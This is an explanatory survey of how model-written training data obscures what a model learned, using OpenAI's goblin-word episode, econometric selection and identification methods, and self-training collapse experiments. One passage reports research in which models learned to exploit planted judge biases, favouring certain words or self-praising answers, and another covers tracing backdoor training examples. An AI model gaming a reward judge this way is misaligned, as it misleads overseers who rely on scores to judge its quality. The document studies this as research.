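# Self-generated training data and the identification of what a model has actually learned

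## What self-generated training data is and why it obscures what a model learned

Self-generated training data is text that a language model wrote and that developers use to train the same model or a later one. It can consist of worked solutions to mathematics problems, answers to users' questions, verdicts on which of two answers is better, or tasks that a model set for itself. The practice has grown quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of model-written answers with roughly 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with OpenThoughts 3 from 2025, which has about 10 billion. Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones as examples for a model to imitate, though the leading labs still value human verdicts on which answer is better.

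Training on model-written text makes it hard to tell why a model's behavior changed. The text contains what the developer meant to teach, but it also reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. Either could explain the change, as could several other factors.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually open account of a developer trying to trace one such change. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's output for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not cause much alarm. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of these creatures became far more common and clustered in conversations where the user had picked "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses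 but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Part of this came from the request for playful language in the Nerdy system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation). But the company also suspected the model's training. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

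The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. This is reasonable, but something else in the same training run could have caused the similar rise by making creature words more likely everywhere. A second run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI reported no such run.

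The figures for what users saw look less even. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures don't outright contradict OpenAI's near-equal proportions, because they compare two released models after all training was complete, whereas OpenAI's proportions come from samples taken during training. Still, a forty-fold rise under Nerdy and a less than two-fold rise under the default personality suggest that the habit didn't spread evenly.

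The habit then entered the training data through a loop that OpenAI describes. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the creature words. Those words become more common in the model's rollouts (the outputs it produces during training), and developers reuse rollouts as examples for the next round of imitation. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never launched GPT-5.5 with it, but mentions in GPT-5.5 still rose above the GPT-5.4 level.

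The most obvious explanation for GPT-5.5's talk of goblins is that it learned the habit from recycled examples. But its training began before anyone had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. The habit may also predate the events OpenAI reconstructed. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year, and OpenAI allows that it may have started before GPT-5.1. OpenAI's fix doesn't identify the cause either, because it combined removing the reward with filtering creature words out of the training data. If goblins vanish from later models, either measure could be the reason.

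All this involved a single noun that anyone could search for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from May 2026, points out that most side effects of training will be harder to spot, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question. It also guesses that such leakage is much more common than the known episodes, which is plausible, but nobody has counted the cases.

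### The training methods and the loops they form

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible output y. This probability distribution, π(y | x), is the model's *policy*. *Sampling* means drawing one output from that distribution, so the same question can get two different answers.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on example outputs by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token of the examples more probable. It does not distinguish the parts of an example that matter from the incidental parts, so training on a correct proof that mentions a goblin teaches the model both the reasoning and the mention of goblins.

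In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a rule scores them, and training makes outputs that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. The score often applies to the whole output, so training also raises the probability of words that merely happen to appear in good answers. Where no program can check an answer, the score may come from a *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons between answers to predict which one a judge would prefer.

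*Distillation* trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". People use the word loosely for any imitation of a stronger model. In the stricter sense, which Lambert traces to the older machine-learning literature, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the teacher chose.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a correction of rank 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Many research experiments rely on LoRA, so their results may not carry over to models that a company trained in full.

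Developers combine these methods into loops in which a model's output becomes training material. The main loops differ in where the text comes from and what, if anything, checks it.

| Loop | Who writes the data | Who judges it | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered outputs | The model itself or an earlier one | Nobody | The next model, through SFT |
| Rejection sampling | The current model, with many answers per prompt | An answer key, a test program or a reward model | The same model, through SFT on the answers that pass |
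| Self-play | The current model, which sets tasks and attempts them, or plays both sides of a game | A program, the rules of the game or the model itself | The same model, usually through RL |
| Synthetic preferences | One or more models, in sets of competing answers | A model acting as judge | A reward model, or the policy directly |
| Repeated distillation | A teacher that was once a student | Often nobody, sometimes a filter | A student that becomes the next teacher |

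Without a judge, repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can gradually remove its rarer content, which is called model collapse. The other loops include a judge at least some of the time, and when they do, it matters what the judge responds to.

Real pipelines combine several of these rows. Lambert describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model from Kimi K2.5, another company's model. During RL, Cursor prompted the model to check its own attempts against a list of common bugs and insert a hint into the text wherever it found one. Cursor then used distillation to train the model on the result. If Composer 2.5 avoids a certain bug, the cause might be the hints, the list, the RL reward or the original Kimi model.

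### What it means to say that a signal taught something

We can make such a question precise by comparing the model with a hypothetical one trained without the intended signal (the label, reward or filter by which the developer meant to teach something) but with everything else equal. The difference between the two is what the model learned from the signal.

Statisticians write this in terms of potential outcomes. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the notation to whole stages of training. Let T be 1 if a stage took place and 0 if it did not, and let Y(T) be some measurement of the final model, such as the share of its answers that mention goblins. The effect of the stage is

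τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

A developer who ran the stage sees only Y(1), so Y(0) has to be estimated or obtained from a second training run. The same definition works on a much smaller scale. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the effect that training on one piece of text has on the model's ability to predict that text. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so comparing one pair of runs can mislead. Research on tracing behaviour to data therefore often averages over several retrained models, although *Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining isn't the only standard for explaining a particular existing model.

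When a model's outputs become later training data, "everything else equal" can mean two things. If OpenAI had never used the Nerdy reward, later rollouts would have contained fewer goblins, and so would the examples drawn from them. Comparing against that case measures the reward's total effect, including through recycled data. Removing the reward only from GPT-5.5's own training, with the examples unchanged, would measure only its direct effect on that model. Testing a filter requires similar care, because removing it leaves more data as well as worse data. A fair comparison keeps the same number of outputs but picks them at random.

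The choice of Y also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports experiments on finding the training examples responsible for a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger occurs in the right kind of prompt. TracIn, a standard method, scored 0.872 (where 1 is perfect) when it tracked the model's raw score for the planted answer, but only 0.481 when it tracked the loss on the response, which was a poor proxy for the behaviour. Removing the top tenth of the examples in the better ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, so that ranking had identified real causes.

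*Identification* is the question of whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation. The term comes from econometrics, where Lewbel (2018) found more than two dozen names for varieties of it in *The Identification Zoo*. Two accounts of how data arose are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for everything observed (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006), so more data of the same kind can't separate them. OpenAI could log a billion more GPT-5.5 conversations and learn the goblin rate to many decimal places, but the faulty reward and the recycled examples would both still fit the data. Training four versions of GPT-5.5, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the creature examples, would separate these explanations. It would also show whether the two causes reinforce each other, in which case no single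 percentage of the goblins could be attributed to either.

Nobody outside the company can run that experiment, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, built a small version of the case that allows some of the missing comparisons. They prompted a model to write answers that always included the word "Goblin", then fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on those answers, using a different system prompt for each copy. They did the same for three other behaviours, with 15 system prompts per behaviour, which produced 120 trained models. Because the examples and the starting model were the same within each comparison, differences in how far the behaviour spread must come from the prompt or from chance.

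"Narrowness" is the rate of the habit under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while the same habit learned under some other prompts did not spread. The habit tended to spread more when the training prompt was already close to the model's default state in its internal activations. The correlation between distance from the default state and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

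Training history also mattered. When the researchers first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under another prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. This drop is weak evidence, since a model that already says "goblin" everywhere will score low on narrowness whatever the second round does. The stronger evidence is that earlier training without a system prompt broadened the spread even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. So a habit learned under one prompt can spread to others, and earlier training affects how much. These results make OpenAI's account of transfer more credible but don't confirm it, because Zhao and colleagues trained far smaller models to imitate examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI used a reward that favoured it.

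### The rival explanations

When a model changes after training on text that a model wrote, the intended signal may be the cause, but there are six other possible explanations. More than one can be true at once.

- The generator's habits. The model that wrote the data had favourite words, recurrent errors and leanings of its own, and the new model picks them up along with the lesson. Some of these inherited traits can pass down a chain of models. For GPT-5.5 this is the recycled-examples story.

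- The generation prompt. Text that a model wrote under instructions to be playful is still playful once the instructions are gone. If developers strip the prompt from an output and reuse the output as an example, the next model learns to write that way by default.

- The filter's side effects. A filter or reward favours whatever raises its score, including things its designers never had in mind; an econometrician would call this a form of selection bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows it happening under controlled conditions. The experimenters planted one bias at a time in the judge that scored a model's answers. With a bias towards certain words, or towards answers that praise themselves, the biased score kept climbing after some point in training while the score without the bias stalled or fell. This happened on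 both datasets they tried. The point at which it began varied a good deal, so a short training run might have looked clean.

- The training procedure. The same weights serve every prompt, so an update made for one setting can alter behaviour in another, and choices such as the learning rate or the use of LoRA affect the result whatever the labels say. The goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, if they did come from the Nerdy reward, got there this way.

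- Prior ability. The model could already do the thing, or already did it now and then, and training only made it more frequent. The users who had met goblins long before GPT-5.4 are a reason to take this seriously.

- Measurement noise. Suppose a word turns up on average in 4 of every 10,000 answers. A fresh batch of 10,000 from the very same model will contain it 8 times or more about once in twenty tries, and that looks like a doubling. ChatGPT's traffic is far too large for an accident of this kind to explain the goblins. Research evaluations often use a few hundred prompts, and there the sensible precaution is a frozen control: an untrained copy of the model, put through the same evaluation to see how much the numbers move when nothing has changed.

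## What econometrics says about samples that depend on the policy

Economists have worked on filtered samples since the 1970s. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and people take jobs partly because of what the jobs pay. A set of model-written solutions that passed a test has the same problem, because a solution's content affects whether it is kept. Collecting more data of either kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

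### Selection as a missing variable

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, described such data with two equations. One gives the outcome of interest, and the other determines whether the analyst sees it:

y = xβ + u

the analyst sees y only if wδ + v > 0

In the wage example, y is a woman's wage and x contains factors that affect it, such as education. The second equation describes her decision to work, which depends on factors w, such as whether she has children. Unmeasured factors go into u and v. If women with unusually high potential wages are also unusually likely to work, u and v are correlated, and the wages of working women overstate what the others could earn.

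Assume that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with v scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome among the visible cases is then

E[y | x, w, visible] = xβ + ρσ · λ(wδ), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Here ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The function λ is the *inverse Mills ratio*. It rises as fewer cases are selected, from about 0.20 when 90% are selected to 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. An ordinary regression on the visible cases omits this term, so its effect shows up in the coefficients of any variables correlated with it. In Heckman's example, women with children can appear to earn lower wages even if children affect only whether their mothers work.

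The same thing can happen with filtered solutions. Suppose a model writes the same average number of checking steps on easy and hard problems, with a standard deviation of 2, and that this number has a correlation of 0.5 with whatever determines whether a solution passes the test. Then ρσ = 1. Compared with all attempts, the solutions that pass average 0.2 more checks on problems where 90% of attempts succeed, and 1.75 more where only 10% do. Someone who saw only the passing solutions would conclude that hard problems make the model write about one and a half more checks, when difficulty has no such effect.

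Heckman treats the extra term as an error to remove. But when a developer fine-tunes on the filtered solutions, the term becomes part of what the next model learns, and that model will write more checks on hard problems. The equations fit equally well whether this is the intended lesson, because checking helps the model get the right answer, or a side effect of a test that happens to favour solutions that look careful.

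Heckman's remedy is to estimate the missing term, λ, and add it to the regression. The analyst uses all the cases, visible or not, to estimate each one's chance of being visible, then computes λ from that chance. This requires some record of the cases that dropped out. Heckman calls a sample *censored* when the analyst can estimate the chance of inclusion from the data, and *truncated* when that is impossible. A lab that keeps its rejected rollouts can read them directly. Someone who downloads a published set of filtered solutions has a truncated sample, and can't work out how far it differs from what the model normally writes. User ratings fall in between, because the company has every answer but ratings only from users who chose to give them.

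The correction depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, cites several studies from around 1980 that found the estimates sensitive to this assumption. If the same variables drive both the outcome and the selection, the method can separate the two only because λ is nonlinear and the rest of the equation is linear, which is a weak basis for a conclusion. Selection can also be harmless. In Heckman's own application, to American women aged 30 to 44, it mattered for estimates of how much they worked but made little difference to estimates of their hourly wages.

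### Bounds that need no assumption about the missing cases

Manski instead begins with what the data imply when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing cases. Suppose a grading program grades 60% of a model's answers and can't read the rest, and 80% of the graded answers are correct. Correct graded answers are 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the total, so the model's accuracy is 48% if every unread answer is wrong and 88% if every one is right. The interval is 40 points wide because 40% of the answers are ungraded, and running the same program on another million answers wouldn't narrow it.

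More generally, for an outcome that must lie between K₀ and K₁, with a share p of values visible and an average m among them,

pm + (1 − p)K₀ ≤ E[y] ≤ pm + (1 − p)K₁.

Econometricians call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. If any values are missing for an outcome with no upper or lower limit, such as a raw reward-model score, the data put no bounds on its mean. But Manski shows that the median still has finite bounds as long as more than half of the values are observed.

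The usual shortcut in the grading example is to report 80%, which assumes that the unread answers resemble the graded ones. Manski points out that the data can't refute this assumption, because it concerns only the ungraded answers.

A second source of verdicts can narrow the range. Suppose the developer randomly assigns each answer to one of two grading programs, both accurate when they return a verdict. The first behaves as above. The second returns a verdict on 70% of its answers and marks 60% of those correct, which gives a range of 42% to 72%. Both ranges must contain the true accuracy, so it lies between 48% and 72%. The choice of program is an *instrumental variable*, something that affects which outcomes the analyst sees but not the outcomes themselves.

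The same reasoning applies to the effect of a training signal, Y(1) − Y(0), when the developer hasn't also done a training run without the signal. If the trained model mentions goblins in 3% of its answers, the signal's effect could in principle be anything from −97 to +3 percentage points. People usually dismiss the lower end because they assume that a model trained without the signal would have behaved much like the model before training. That assumption is often reasonable, but it ignores whatever else the training run changed.

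### When early results decide what to sample next

So far the rule for what gets into the sample has been fixed, but in many experiments it changes as results come in. Statisticians study this with *bandits*, models named after slot machines. Each "arm" pays out at an unknown average rate, and an algorithm chooses which arm to pull next.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the usual algorithms make every arm look worse than it is, on average. A small example shows how. Two arms each pay 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pay 0. The experimenter draws once from each, then draws a third time from whichever is ahead, tossing a coin if they are level. The four possible starts are equally likely:

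| Arm 1's first draw | Arm 2's first draw | Arm that gets the third draw | Arm 1's expected average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Either, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | Arm 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | Arm 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Either, by coin toss | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although arm 1's true rate is 0.5. When the arm starts well, it tends to be drawn again, which pulls its average back towards 0.5. When it starts badly, it tends not to be drawn again, so its average stays low.

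Each draw is fair. Over many repetitions, arm 1 gets an average of 1.5 draws and 0.75 successes per experiment, so pooling every draw gives a success rate of exactly 0.5. The bias appears when someone averages within each experiment, which is the only option for a person with one experiment.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, a better record must never make an arm less likely to be chosen, other things equal. Second, if the algorithm does not choose an arm, that arm's results must not influence which of the others it chooses. Nie and colleagues show that several standard algorithms satisfy both conditions. They also test two remedies, one of which is to set aside separate draws for estimation.

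A developer faces this problem when comparing, say, ten prompt templates for generating training solutions and sending more problems to the templates with the best pass rates so far. The recorded pass rates will tend to be too low, and a template that the developer dropped early may be better than its record. If a system instead gives extra attempts to whatever has the worst record, the recorded pass rates tend to be too high, because the theorem then applies to failure rates. The theorem assumes that each arm's true rate stays constant, which holds for a frozen model. During reinforcement learning the model changes between rounds, so early pass rates are out of date as well as biased.

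Reporting only the winning arm can reverse the direction of the bias. In the example above, each arm has an expected average of 0.4375, below the true 0.5, but the arm that finishes ahead has an expected average of 0.6875. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) analyse such reversals in general in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one of their cases, a company tests each prototype of an online service until its average revenue crosses a threshold or time runs out. The averages are too high overall, but too low among the prototypes that the company discards. So to correct a number for adaptive sampling, a developer also needs to know how it was selected for reporting.

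Wang, Chen and Lu (2026, *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*) worked out how quickly the downward bias fades under UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the averages of arms with few draws. If one arm is clearly the best, the bias in its average is negligible. The bias is worst when several arms tie for best. Measured in standard errors, the bias in a tied arm's average shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of draws. For two tied arms that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, the leading term of their formula gives a bias of about 13% of a standard error after a thousand draws and nearly 10% after a million.

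The adaptive bias shrinks slowly, but it's also small. Sampling two equally good arms evenly and then picking the better-looking one overstates its quality by about 56% of a standard error, so a developer who reports only the best of several templates has a bigger problem than one who sampled them adaptively. Within the family of algorithms that Wang and colleagues study, halving the adaptive bias also means losing about four times as much reward to inferior arms.

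### When decisions change what the data would show

Unlike the arms of a bandit, people react to the policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments could not safely predict the effect of a new economic policy from relationships in past data, because those relationships reflect choices people made under the old policy, and a new one will change their choices. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which showed low unemployment in times of high inflation. Some economists read this as a trade-off that governments could exploit. But once people expect higher inflation, they take it into account in their decisions, and the relationship shifts.

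The *Lucas critique* applies to reward models because the correlations they learn can depend on the policy that produced their training data. Suppose citations usually accompanied accurate claims in the answers used to train a reward model. The reward model learns to favour citations, the policy learns to produce them, and soon it attaches them to inaccurate claims too. Lucas's argument relies on people reasoning about the new rules, but here the training updates are enough to break the correlation, because they reinforce whatever scored well.

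In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of feedback into a general theory. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In credit scoring, an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), customers may adjust their finances to suit the scoring model, so D(θ) changes when the lender changes the model. Each round of retraining consists of deploying θₜ, collecting data from D(θₜ), and setting θₜ₊₁ to the parameters with the lowest loss on those data.

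A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it brings about, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the data it brings about. A stable model need not be optimal. The standard guarantees that retraining converges to a stable model apply only if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the parameters, relative to the curvature of the loss.

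*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects these stability results to the retraining of language models. When a model trains on its own rollouts, its parameters affect the training data directly, without customers having to react. So if a habit survives five rounds of retraining, a developer can conclude that it is stable under this loop, but not that the intended signal keeps it there.

Testing a model on its existing users can mislead in a similar way. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effects of a model's predictions on the people in the sample from their effects on the wider population. In their worst case, an app's existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the evaluation looks best when the model is failing in the wider population.

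### An error that grows with each round

A faulty measurement makes such a loop worse. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, show this with a delivery platform that pays bonuses to its riders. The platform has S active users and sets a proportional bonus level, A = θₚS. Each period's true value to the firm is θ\*SA − ½A², where θ\* is the unknown effectiveness of bonuses. But riders on large bonuses press customers for good ratings, which inflates the measured value by βA² on average.

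The manager, who is assumed to know the cost ½A², adds it back and regresses the result on SA to estimate θ\*. Because A = θₚS, the measurement error βA² equals βθₚSA. In the regression, this error is indistinguishable from extra effectiveness, so the estimate is θ\* + βθₚ. The manager then uses this estimate as the new θₚ, collects new data, and estimates again.

With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a manager who starts at the correct 0.25 gets an estimate of 0.375, then 0.4375, then about 0.47. The estimates approach θ\*/(1 − β) = 0.5, twice the true value. Li and colleagues call the gap, βθ\*/(1 − β), the *reinforcement bias*. A single analysis at the correct policy would be off by only 0.125. If bonuses also bring in future users, the gap widens, reaching 0.36 in the most extreme case Li and colleagues calculate. At the limit, the manager's estimate and policy agree, so the manager can't detect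 the error from the data.

The recycling of goblins that OpenAI described is similar, but the delivery formula can't predict where it would stop. The formula assumes that the error grows at a particular rate as the policy changes, and a developer would have to measure that rate for a real reward model.

A misspecified theory can create a feedback loop even when every measurement is correct. Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, give the example of a firm that thinks only education makes workers productive. In their example, education is correlated with productivity among majority workers but not among minority workers. As the firm hires more majority workers, its records seem to confirm the theory more strongly, and it favours educated applicants more.

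To correct for this, Li and colleagues use an instrument, a variable that shifts the decision but is unrelated to the measurement error. The algorithm first uses the instrument to predict the relevant features of the situation and the action, then updates its estimate of long-run value using only the predicted part, which is free of the error. The instrument must also affect the next period only through the current situation and action. In their study of firms that buy back their own shares, short-term market mood may influence both the decision to buy and the measured return. Narrowly missing an earnings target gives managers a separate reason to buy, so Li and colleagues use these near misses as an instrument. Exploration (trying actions that look inferior) doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the rewards measured for those actions are wrong too.

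Suppose a developer training a model wants to use an instrument to find out whether longer answers are more accurate. A simple comparison is misleading because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Adding "answer at length" to a random half of the prompts would break the connection with difficulty, provided the instruction affects accuracy only through length. (Randomly assigned rewards are another source of outside variation.) But if the judge overrates long answers, the instruction is useless as an instrument, because it makes answers longer and so also increases the judge's error. The developer then needs a better judge. The delivery example has the same problem, since it's hard to think of anything that would raise the bonus without also giving riders more reason to chase ratings.

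### What developers can do that economists rarely can

Developers can get the missing evidence much more easily than most economists can. An economist can't rerun a decade with different wages, but a developer can retrain a model without the suspect reward. A developer who saved the rejected answers can also examine them. In the grading example, having people grade a few hundred randomly chosen unread answers would shrink the 40-point range to a few points of sampling error. The main obstacle is cost, because companies may be unwilling to repeat their largest training runs, and results from smaller runs may not carry over.

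Developers also have the advantage of knowing the sampling probabilities. An economist has to estimate the chance that a woman works, whereas a developer can compute π(y | x), the probability that the model writes output y in response to prompt x. The developer can therefore use *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each output by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. To estimate how a different policy π′ would score, the developer multiplies each output's reward by π′(y | x) / π(y | x) and averages the results.

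For example, suppose a model uses method A 90% of the time and succeeds on 50% of those attempts, and uses method B 10% of the time and succeeds on 80%. The developer can estimate the success rate of a policy that uses each method half the time, without running it, by giving A a weight of 5/9 and B a weight of 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.65, which is the new policy's correct success rate.

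Weighting corrects only for how often outputs were sampled, so if the judge overrates method B, the weighted estimate contains the same error. A developer also knows the probabilities only for the model's own part in the process. The developer can't compute the chance that a user would rate an answer, and may have no probabilities for text from another company's model.

The most serious limit is the *overlap condition*, which requires the old policy to give some probability to everything the new one might do. If the model never used method B, there are no method B outputs to reweight. Wang and colleagues make the same point about bandit algorithms like UCB1, which choose an arm by a fixed rule and so give the others a probability of zero. Language models normally sample at random, so almost any text has some probability, but many developers cut off the least likely tokens, which makes some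 outputs impossible. Even without a cut-off, an output with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in a million samples.

The problem is worse for long outputs, because the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer gets a weight of about 21,000. A few such answers can then determine the estimate.

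*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides some evidence of how narrow a trained model's range of outputs is. It measures entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. In models trained further after initially learning to predict text, entropy was three to four times lower when the model continued its own writing than when it continued text from elsewhere. When these models were given an open-ended prompt, the topic of their response was largely fixed before the first word. Other outputs may still have nonzero probability, but these results suggest that sampling the same model again will mostly produce similar text.

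Manski explains why better statistical methods can't fill such a gap. Two theories can make the same predictions wherever there are data and different predictions everywhere else, and no test on the existing data will separate them. Assuming that the outcome changes smoothly doesn't help either, because smoothness alone doesn't determine how far beyond the data the analyst can extrapolate. The analyst can judge which theory is more plausible, or collect data where their predictions differ. A developer would collect the missing kind of output, perhaps by changing the prompt or using a different model. Either can supply examples of method B, but those examples will also reflect other effects of the prompt or model that produced them.

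## Training on unfiltered outputs and model collapse

In the simplest loop, a model answers a set of prompts, developers fine-tune it on the answers without judging them, and the new model answers the prompts again. Nobody has chosen this data to teach a particular behavior. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) notes that such training only pushes the next model to imitate the current one. Yet models trained this way change, often in the same direction each time. The same changes can happen in loops with a judge, where they are easy to mistake for effects of the judging.

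### Why exact samples teach nothing on average

Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the model's weights in the direction that raises log π(y) fastest, which is the gradient ∇log π(y). (The prompt x stays fixed, so the notation leaves it out.) If the answers come from the model itself, each one turns up with probability π(y), and the average push is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

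The last step works because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are.

For example, a model might answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, with a single adjustable score controlling the balance. Training on a "yes" raises the score by 0.3 times the learning rate, and training on a "no" lowers it by 0.7 times the learning rate. The common answer turns up more often but moves the score less, so the changes cancel on average: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

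This covers only the average update from the current weights, and any single batch still changes the model. But if the model drifts the same way across runs, the cause must be a departure from the ideal of unlimited exact samples, each used once.

Real training departs from it in several ways. Many developers use *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least p. If "yes" has a probability of 0.96 and p is 0.95, the model will always answer "yes". Each update then raises the score by 0.04 times the learning rate, and the model never produces a "no" that would lower it. Developers also often train on each answer more than once. After the first pass, the model has moved towards that answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh draw from the current model and the second update need not average out to zero.

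### Five rounds on a small model

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) switched these departures off one at a time. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each, with top-p at 0.95. They then fine-tuned it on its own answers with LoRA, in two passes, and ran this cycle for five rounds. No one checked whether the answers were right.

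The model's entropy on the answers it wrote fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117, with each round retaining about 79.5% of the previous round's entropy. The retained percentage changed when the loop was changed. The table's third column shows how far the model's confidence ended above or below its accuracy on a separate test. The two were equal at the start.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds | Runs |
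|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% | +4.9 points | 3 |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 85.6% | +2.6 points | 1 |
| A random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% | −0.3 points | 3 |
| All the answers, one pass | 94.4% | −1.7 points | 3 |
| Exact sampling, one pass | 100.3% | −7.3 points | 1 |

Removing both departures stopped the sharpening, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of successive rounds add up, the second pass accounts for 68% to 74% of the sharpening, depending on which departure is removed first, and truncation accounts for the rest.

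However, dropping the second pass also halves the amount of training. Training twice on half the answers took the same number of steps as training once on all of them, and got about 60% of the single pass's benefit. When the number of steps is equal, repetition and truncation look about equally important. Truncation also gets worse over successive rounds. At the start, 73% of the model's tokens were so predictable that top-p left only one option, and after five rounds 90% were.

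### Why confidence moved and accuracy did not

Sumit and colleagues tested each model on 600 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. To explain how a model can sharpen so much and still score about the same, they separate two properties of its confidence.

One property is the overall level of confidence, which is controlled by *temperature*. A model divides its scores for the options by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. For example, halving the temperature turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option the model favours, so accuracy stays the same. The other property is *discrimination*, which is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that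 a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise.

So most of the change was in temperature, which makes sense for a training loop that doesn't check answers for correctness. Truncation and repetition favour outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, but they provide no information about which answers are right.

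The change was also easy to miss because the original model was already very overconfident, with a mean confidence of 96.3%, which left little room for an increase. Sumit and colleagues therefore chose a temperature that matched the original model's confidence to its accuracy, then applied the same temperature to the later models. At that temperature, standard self-training left the model 4.9 points too confident.

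Temperature didn't fully explain the change, though. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The version with both departures removed had flat entropy but ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. That was a single run, but it suggests that a model can look unchanged on the text it trains on while changing elsewhere.

Replacing half of each round's answers with the dataset's reference answers, a common defence against collapse, left the model 19 points underconfident. This error was almost four times as large as the overconfidence produced by the standard loop. Adding real data as a safeguard therefore introduces another cause of change in the model.

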